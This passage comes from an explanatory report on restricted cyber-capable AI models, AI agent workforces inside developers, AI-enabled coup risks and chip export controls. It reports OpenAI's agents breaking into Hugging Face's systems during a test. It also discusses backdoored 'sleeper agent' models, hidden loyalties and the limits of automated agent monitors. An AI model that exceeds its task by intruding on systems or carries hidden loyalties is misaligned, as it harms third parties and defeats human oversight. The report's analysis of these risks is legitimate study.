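Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak security programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were next, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners got the full cyber capability at first. OpenAI planned to extend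 it to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

In November OpenAI gave some approved customers a further advantage. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, another tier, which is for people who attack systems to test them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". These customers therefore have a better model for the job as well as fewer refusals.

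### The developer's head start

Developers always have their best models before anyone else. OpenAI was evaluating Astra internally by 7 August, at least 27 days before the first customers got it. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April, so the finished model was probably at most about four months old at release. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement in April, which puts the company roughly three months ahead of the public.

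Some delay is desirable, because a developer has to test a model before selling it. But the public doesn't catch up with the developer when the model comes out. By 28 August, six days before Astra's release, OpenAI had already restarted a large training run for future versions. A developer can also use an unreleased model itself, whatever its customers are allowed to do.

A model can do harm even if its developer doesn't release it. While taking a cybersecurity test during the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident as one reason for stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

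### Approval and payment

The gap between approved and ordinary customers comes mostly from what they are permitted to do. Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks, while Fable scored slightly lower, at 74.6, because its safeguards interfered with a few of them. The gap can be almost total in hacking. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cyberattacks, the classifiers stopped it from making any progress.

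Anthropic can widen or narrow this gap by adjusting a filter, without training a new model. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

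Security teams that want fewer blocks have to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers of access that the company introduced in October. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud company wait about five more. Individuals need a paid plan and can get only the tier for defensive work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for the highest tier.

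Money matters for ordinary use too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only paid plans, and OpenAI's September rollout of Astra also covered only paid ChatGPT plans. The prices for software developers, who pay by the token, have fallen quickly:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | $25 / $125 |
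| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | The public, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Approved partners | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Selected organisations, then paying customers | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Paying customers, with safeguards | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Approved organisations | $8 / $40 |

An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $50 to run with Mythos Preview in April, and it costs $16 with Fable 5.2. Someone who can't afford the best model today may be able to afford an equally good one within a year.

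Besides price, a shortage of computing capacity can limit access to a model. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks because it couldn't predict demand, and planned to charge extra after that. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that by November the basic paid plan let customers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

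Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that paid models add a new layer to the old inequality in access to lawyers and doctors. Falling prices weaken this argument for a single question or report, but less so for work that needs many agents. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential problems, or nearly $1,300 each. A volunteer who maintains open-source software could pass every check and still be unable to pay for such a search.

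The companies have tried to make up for this with subsidies. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects with security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But the companies also choose who gets this help.

### How long a lead lasts

A restricted model keeps its users ahead only until others can get an equally capable one. That may eventually be an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against generalising from that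 figure.

If the institute's estimate held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its hacking ability sometime between early August and early November 2026. It may have taken longer, because the typical lag is a poor guide to how quickly others can copy an unusually large jump. Developers also try to slow distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. When Fable 5's classifiers detect possible distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

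How much a four-month lead is worth depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose the number of flaws that the best model finds in a week doubles every *D* months. Someone who is *L* months ahead will then find more flaws than someone with the older model by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

A four-month lead gives a factor of about 1.5 if the doubling time is seven months, 2 if it is four months, and 4 if it is two months. The gap in results can therefore grow even if the lead in months stays the same.

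Recent models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in this work. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published flaws, the newer model missed about 10 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for the older one.

A short lead also matters more when the harm is permanent. A buyer with a weak bargaining agent overpays for four months and can then switch to a better one. But if criminals steal a hospital's patient records in the first week, the hospital can't undo the theft by getting a better model in the fifth month.

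### What defenders can do with the time

The best argument for restriction is that it lets defenders repair software before attackers have an equally good model. People without access to the model also benefit in absolute terms. After OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the 27-year-old flaw, everyone who installed the update was safer.

But a patch protects users only once they install it. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in some software on day 1, the software's maker publishes a patch on day 30, and a hospital with an overworked IT department installs it on day 150. If criminals get a comparable model on day 120, they have a month to find the flaw and attack the hospital.

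Attackers may not need to find a flaw themselves, because a published fix can reveal where it was. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, but Astra also did much better than its predecessor on a newer set of flaws. Early access therefore helps software makers and large companies more than it helps organisations that are slow to update.

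Restriction can also shut out some of the people it is meant to help. Some security researchers complain that even with Daybreak Blue they are at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. When OpenAI refuses a researcher's request, the researcher has to find another tool or do the work by hand.

### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners for Mythos Preview. Early access is partly a positional benefit for them, because a smaller rival without the model may miss flaws that they catch and lose customers to them.

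Anthropic publishes the criteria it uses to decide who gets access. It considers the kind of work an organisation does, whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether someone might divert the model or force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access after granting it, and its published rules include no appeal. A company that Anthropic turns down has no independent body to ask whether the decision was fair.

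Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it judges. In October it was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build security products for their own customers on these models. In November its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, began running on Mythos 5.2, and business customers could use it without going through the verification programme. There may be a good safety reason for this, since Anthropic can watch its own product more closely than someone else's, but it still gives Anthropic an advantage over the companies waiting to apply. OpenAI has a similar interest, because according to Fortune it sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

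Anthropic made a similar complaint about the US government in June. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. A security company that Anthropic turns down could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same. The order also limited Anthropic's power, because the government needed only one letter to take the company's best models off the market. Customers abroad therefore depended on Washington as well as Anthropic for access to the models, and they already depended on Washington for advanced chips.

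### The case for open weights

No company has to decide who can use an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one without an account, adapt it to a local language or an unusual job, and keep private data on their own machines. Outside researchers can examine it for hidden faults. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June, but nobody outside the hospital could have switched off an open-weight model running on its own computers.

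Opponents reply that criminals get the same freedom. A developer's classifiers normally run on its own servers, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them and can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see what people do with their copies. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps records of Fable and Mythos use for 30 days by default so that it can detect attacks. A developer that discovers a danger after releasing a model's weights can't recall the copies.

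The strength of this reply depends on what attackers can already get. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, restricting another one inconveniences honest users and hardly slows criminals. If the restricted model is the first of its kind, the restriction may give defenders several months, and the value of that time depends on how many flaws they repair. This is a good reason to restrict new hacking abilities at first and widen access as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have widened access in stages, but neither has committed to a date for lifting the remaining cyber limits.

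A lead of four to seven months would allow much less preparation in biology than in computing. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine against a new virus and giving it to billions of people takes far longer. That is a reason to restrict dangerous biological help for longer, and to be more careful about releasing the weights of a model that can provide it. Such restrictions also hinder honest scientists, because Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model unless Anthropic has approved the researcher.

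## AI developers with a workforce of AI agents

Before an AI company releases a model, it can put thousands of copies to work on building the next one. Its people and agents together form a hybrid collective, and the leading developers are probably the most capable such collectives. No individual can match them, so power depends on what a developer's leaders can do with this workforce and who could stop them.

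### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran through nights and weekends, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people with a 40-hour week. Hours are a poor measure of how much the agents achieved, because an agent can finish a person's day of programming in minutes or spend hours on a mistake that a person would notice at once.

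Ordinary job statistics don't help much either. Epoch AI points out that the tasks they list are far too broad to track the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely alone. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

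Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and it didn't reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26 per cent figure depends most on where the grader drew the line between levels 3 and 4. More than 60 per cent of the work was rated level 3, so a slightly more generous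 grader could have produced a much higher figure, and a stricter one a much lower figure.

OpenAI published similar evidence eleven days earlier. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

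OpenAI measured its agents' working time and found that in mid-August they put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a human researcher worked, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The heaviest tenth of users each ran agents that would have cost an outside customer more than $7,000 a day, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. At that rate, 250 working days would cost more than $1.75 million per researcher, which few universities could pay.

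People still did much of the difficult work. They stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at a task that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents rarely planned research at a high level, and people decided which results to pursue.

### How much faster is the research?

A company can write more code and run more experiments without making better models any sooner. The best independent evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

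METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the increase was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test results. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

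Anthropic's own published estimates had been below a doubling. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put the increase at 1.5 times or more in September, and at about 1.7 times in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looks only at released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

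Anthropic's employees thought the effect was much larger. In informal polls, those with the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. But even if the employees were right, the company as a whole would speed up by much less. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research that took 100 days would then take about 50, with 45 of them spent on the unchanged part, so it would go only twice as fast. If AI did its part instantly, research would still go just 2.2 times as fast. At Anthropic, the slow part already includes people checking code, according to The Decoder.

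METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the evidence would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

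That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust METR. The group is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has also disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

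### What a group can do that a person can't

Companies and states have long out-thought individuals by hiring many people, who can divide up the work and check it. If three reviewers each judge a result correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time.

Copies of one AI model gain less from checking one another's work than independent reviewers do, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and always err together, their majority vote is also right only 80 per cent of the time. A team of 30,000 similar agents can try far more ideas than a single agent, but all of them may miss the same flaw.

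AI agents may matter less for the capability they add to a developer than for how few people its leaders would then need, because employees can refuse orders or resign. In August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership attempted a coup in Moscow, which collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within a week after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff.

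Employees can also warn outsiders. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

A leader who needs many people's help to commit a crime will struggle to keep it secret. Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody talks is 90 per cent with 10 helpers, 37 per cent with 100, and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because they assume that helpers act independently, and real people influence one another.

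A workforce of agents could weaken this protection long before it replaces everyone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each of the 100 might have more influence than before, because they would be hard to replace. But a leader can choose 100 people for personal loyalty much more easily than 10,000.

Anthropic supervises its agents mostly with automated monitors. One checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. This system may catch an agent that disobeys the company, but it offers much less protection if an agent obeys an improper order from the company's leaders, because the leaders decide what the monitors look for.

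In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho applies the same reasoning to whole countries. Carvalho argues that elites have always needed other people to work and fight for them, and that human-level AI and capable robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to dismantle public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

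He may give too little weight to votes. Retired people no longer work, yet democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. A population that had lost its economic value could also protect itself by voting. But that protection depends on officials and soldiers respecting election results, and AI might replace them too.

### How a small group might seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use future AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The paper concerns AI that surpasses human experts at most of the work that governments, armies and AI companies do. The group might come from any of these institutions.

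Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A general or an official is also loyal to the law, to colleagues and to their own conscience, and may refuse an order that violates those loyalties. An AI system has only the dispositions that its developers give it. Each replacement might look sensible because the AI would be cheaper or better at the job, but together the replacements would remove the people who could have refused such orders.

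The second premise is that AI systems could have hidden loyalties. A developer's leaders might secretly train a model to favour them, and the model might behave normally until an army or a ministry depended on it. If that model also helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Nobody has publicly identified a commercial model with a hidden loyalty of this kind. But in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. So a buyer couldn't rule out a hidden loyalty just because a model had behaved well in ordinary use.

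The third premise is that a few people could have exclusive access to decisive capabilities, for example in strategy, persuasion, weapons research or hacking. When a company restricts a dangerous model, it keeps the model away from criminals, but it also leaves fewer people with access to the model's full abilities.

A coup wouldn't necessarily need all three. A president whose army openly consisted of AI systems under his personal command wouldn't need hidden loyalties, but a company's leaders would depend on them much more because they don't command an army.

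The first premise doesn't describe current AI well. A leader with bad intentions couldn't rely on agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, though AI that acts on nobody's behalf is dangerous in other ways. Developers are working hard to make agents more obedient, which prevents accidents but also makes the agents more useful to such a leader. An agent that followed instructions but refused clearly illegal ones would reduce both risks, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in such refusals.

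### Could one developer pull away?

Rival developers are an obstacle to any plan that depends on exclusive access. If three companies have similar models, none can easily use its own to dominate the others, and a government can turn to one for help against another. Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research.

Whether automation widens a developer's lead depends mostly on how soon its rivals automate too. Suppose one developer is four months ahead and doubles its pace. If its rival never speeds up, the lead after a year equals 16 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival doubles its own pace four months later, the lead grows to eight months of progress at the old pace and then stops growing, which leaves the rival still four months behind in calendar time.

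To keep pulling away, the leader would have to speed up again and again. Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If $w$ is how many times more work each step needs than the last, and $s$ is how many times faster each step makes research, then the time per step changes as follows:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T_{\text{last}} \times \frac{w}{s}$$

Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each step makes research 1.5 times faster. If each step needs 1.25 times as much work as the last, the second takes 10 months and the third a little over 8. If each step needs twice as much work as the last, the second takes 16 months and progress slows down, even though the AI keeps improving.

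METR's finding that the pace has doubled doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. Compute could become a limit because agents, experiments, training and safety work all need chips. Monitoring can use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the OpenAI agents it checks, according to irtafax.

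METR's report covers only one company, so it can't show whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals. OpenAI describes similar changes in its own research. McCandlish's reason for the redactions also suggests that other developers could copy what Anthropic is doing if they knew the details. Companies can't easily keep such details secret while they depend on researchers who may leave for a competitor. If agents did most of the research, companies would depend less on these researchers and could protect a lead more easily.

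Competition could also end for political reasons. A government might merge the leading developers into a single national project, for instance to stay ahead of another country. The public would then have no rival company to turn to, whether or not research feedback was strong.

### Factories, soldiers and governments

To take over a country, even a developer far ahead of its rivals would need not just good ideas but time to build weapons, find energy and transport goods. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's examples of what self-improving AI couldn't speed up, such as learning a drug's effects over decades or holding an election before the constitution allows.

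These limits protect well against a company that tries to build its own army, but less well against someone who takes over existing forces. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. The person seizing power would only need to keep others from intervening, not out-produce the country.

Today, people make up nearly all the world's armies and civil services, so a would-be dictator still has to persuade many of them. This is probably the strongest reason not to expect such a coup soon. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push governments into replacing soldiers with AI, because an army that refuses might lose to one that doesn't. But armies buy equipment over years and with public money, so a parliament that funds autonomous weapons has time to ask who can give them orders and whether they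 would obey an illegal one.

Governments also have a great deal of power over AI companies. A developer's data centres stand on a state's territory and use its electricity, and the state can imprison the developer's leaders. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic switch off its two best models with a single letter. A chief executive who openly challenged the state would probably lose quickly.

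But a government may not want to use this power. When Anthropic's chief executive called for regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reports. Companies can also gain influence without breaking the law. Carvalho expects the largest developers to become partners of the security services and grow so important that they could hurt a country by cutting off its access to AI. A government that depended on one company for its defence would find it hard to punish that company.

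The state's power over developers also does not protect against the state's own leaders. A president who can order a company to withdraw a model might also order it to provide one that obeys only him. A coup of this kind seems more plausible than one by a company acting alone, because the president already commands soldiers and officials and would need AI mainly to replace those who refuse his orders. Courts, parliaments and the company's remaining staff would then have to provide the safeguards.

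### What experts think of the risk

No country has had an AI-enabled coup, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. Expert opinion is a weak substitute, but it shows how seriously people in the field take the wider problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

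For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would take no new measures, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the four risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
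|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Centralisation of power came fourth, but only 0.02 points behind the top three, so its exact rank means little. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, after weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8 per cent.

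Saeri and colleagues defined the risk behind the 18 per cent figure as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. This could happen through ordinary business, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, which the stock market can lose in a day. Far worse outcomes also counted, such as more than a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

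The probability is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 to 25 per cent and reflects only the variation among the experts who answered. These experts have no proven record as forecasters, and they may be more worried than other experts because they specialise in AI risks and some volunteered for the study. They also answered before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures on AI research, which might have raised or lowered their estimates.

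The experts expected practical measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from centralised power by about two-fifths, and from competition by nearly three-fifths. This comparison is rough because the experts may have imagined different measures. One expert called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it.

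## Export controls and the distribution of AI chips among countries

The US government has power over Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no leading AI developer on their territory and few of the chips that AI models run on. Without chips, a country can't run its own large workforce of AI agents, however good its engineers are.

### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) describes a dataset of the large computers that companies and governments use for AI. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China had about 15 per cent. The US computers were equivalent to 850,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, compared with 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union.

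The American lead over China is five to one by the percentages and nearly eight to one by the chip counts. The chip counts weight fast 8-bit arithmetic more heavily, and fewer of China's chips seem to support it. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, though Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data. *Compute Power by Geography*, a newer chart from Visuals for Humans, shows the United States with 77.6 per cent and China with 10.8 per cent.

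China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a five-to-one American lead in AI chips is about twenty to one per person. The total matters more for weapons research, where one good design is enough, while the amount per person matters more for services like tutoring, where every child needs a share.

American companies own most of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. They also build data centres abroad, so a country can host chips without controlling them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore ask in *AI Compute Sovereignty* how much AI computing power is on each country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres there, and which country's companies supply the chips. If Microsoft owned a data centre in Brazil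 that ran on Nvidia chips, Brazil could enforce its privacy law there but couldn't make Nvidia supply more chips.

Only 34 countries host public AI computing power, and 24 have enough to train models, according to Oxford research cited in Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty*. About 160 countries are listed as having none, but the count covers only data centres that rent out their chips, so some of these countries could have private or university machines.

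### What ten times as many chips can do

Every copy of a model needs chips, so the number of chips a country has limits how many copies it can run at once. It also limits which models the country can train, because training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for months.

Suppose two countries have the same model, but the first has a million chips and the second has 100,000. Each uses half its chips to run the model and half to train the next one, and each chip can run ten agents at a time. The first country then has 5 million agents and the second has 500,000. If the next model takes 200,000 chip-months to train, the first country needs 12 days and the second needs four months. The first country could instead spend four months training a model that needs ten times as much computing. The second would need more than three years to train that model, which would be out of date before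 it was finished.

Ten times as many agents won't necessarily give the larger country ten times as much power. If 300,000 agents can process every tax return in either country, additional agents add nothing to that job. Additional agents help more in searching for flaws in a rival's software, where each one might find something new, although the returns still diminish. The smaller country could also find a way to run its model with a tenth of the computing power. It would then have as many agents as the larger country, at least until the larger one copied the method.

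### The H200 and the limits on both sides

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips that are critical for military advantage.

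In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best. BIS then began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

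In January, Chinese officials restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to special cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had held off on buying after guidance from their government, which reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

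On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November show that the trade could have been much larger, with 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records list the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

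An H200 has about the same maximum computing power as an H100. If the other approved chips are similar, the whole batch would equal about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put at 15 million H100s in January. The batch would also roughly equal all the AI computing power China had in March 2025, if Pilz and colleagues are right that the real totals were five to ten times those in their dataset.

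Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from the H200 and related chips in China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Financial Express cites reports that several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at about $27,000 a chip, the price implied by earlier Chinese orders, $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000. The 600,000 may be an overestimate, or may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

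Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, without explaining why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Georgetown University researcher who says China had already refused most deliveries. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government was the main barrier to H200s entering China.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is the computing power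 of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to such a customer.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If that is roughly right, Chinese demand for rented chips was far larger than Nvidia's direct sales of H200s to China. The gap in access to chips between American and Chinese companies was therefore probably narrower than the locations of data centres suggested.

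### Did the controls widen the gap?

China's share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data fell from about 40 per cent in early 2022 to about 15 per cent in March 2025. The controls began during that period, so they may have caused some of the fall. But American companies also increased their spending greatly, which would have reduced China's share anyway. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure that the 40 per cent figure was accurate, because a few machines can change the shares in such a small dataset.

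Smuggling has made the controls less effective but has not eliminated their effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Epoch AI thinks China would need millions of chips to come close to the large American companies.

The controls seem to have had less effect on the quality of Chinese models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and open-weight models as a group are only months behind the leading models. A developer with few chips can still concentrate them on training one good model, but it can't serve as many customers or run as many agents and experiments as a developer with more.

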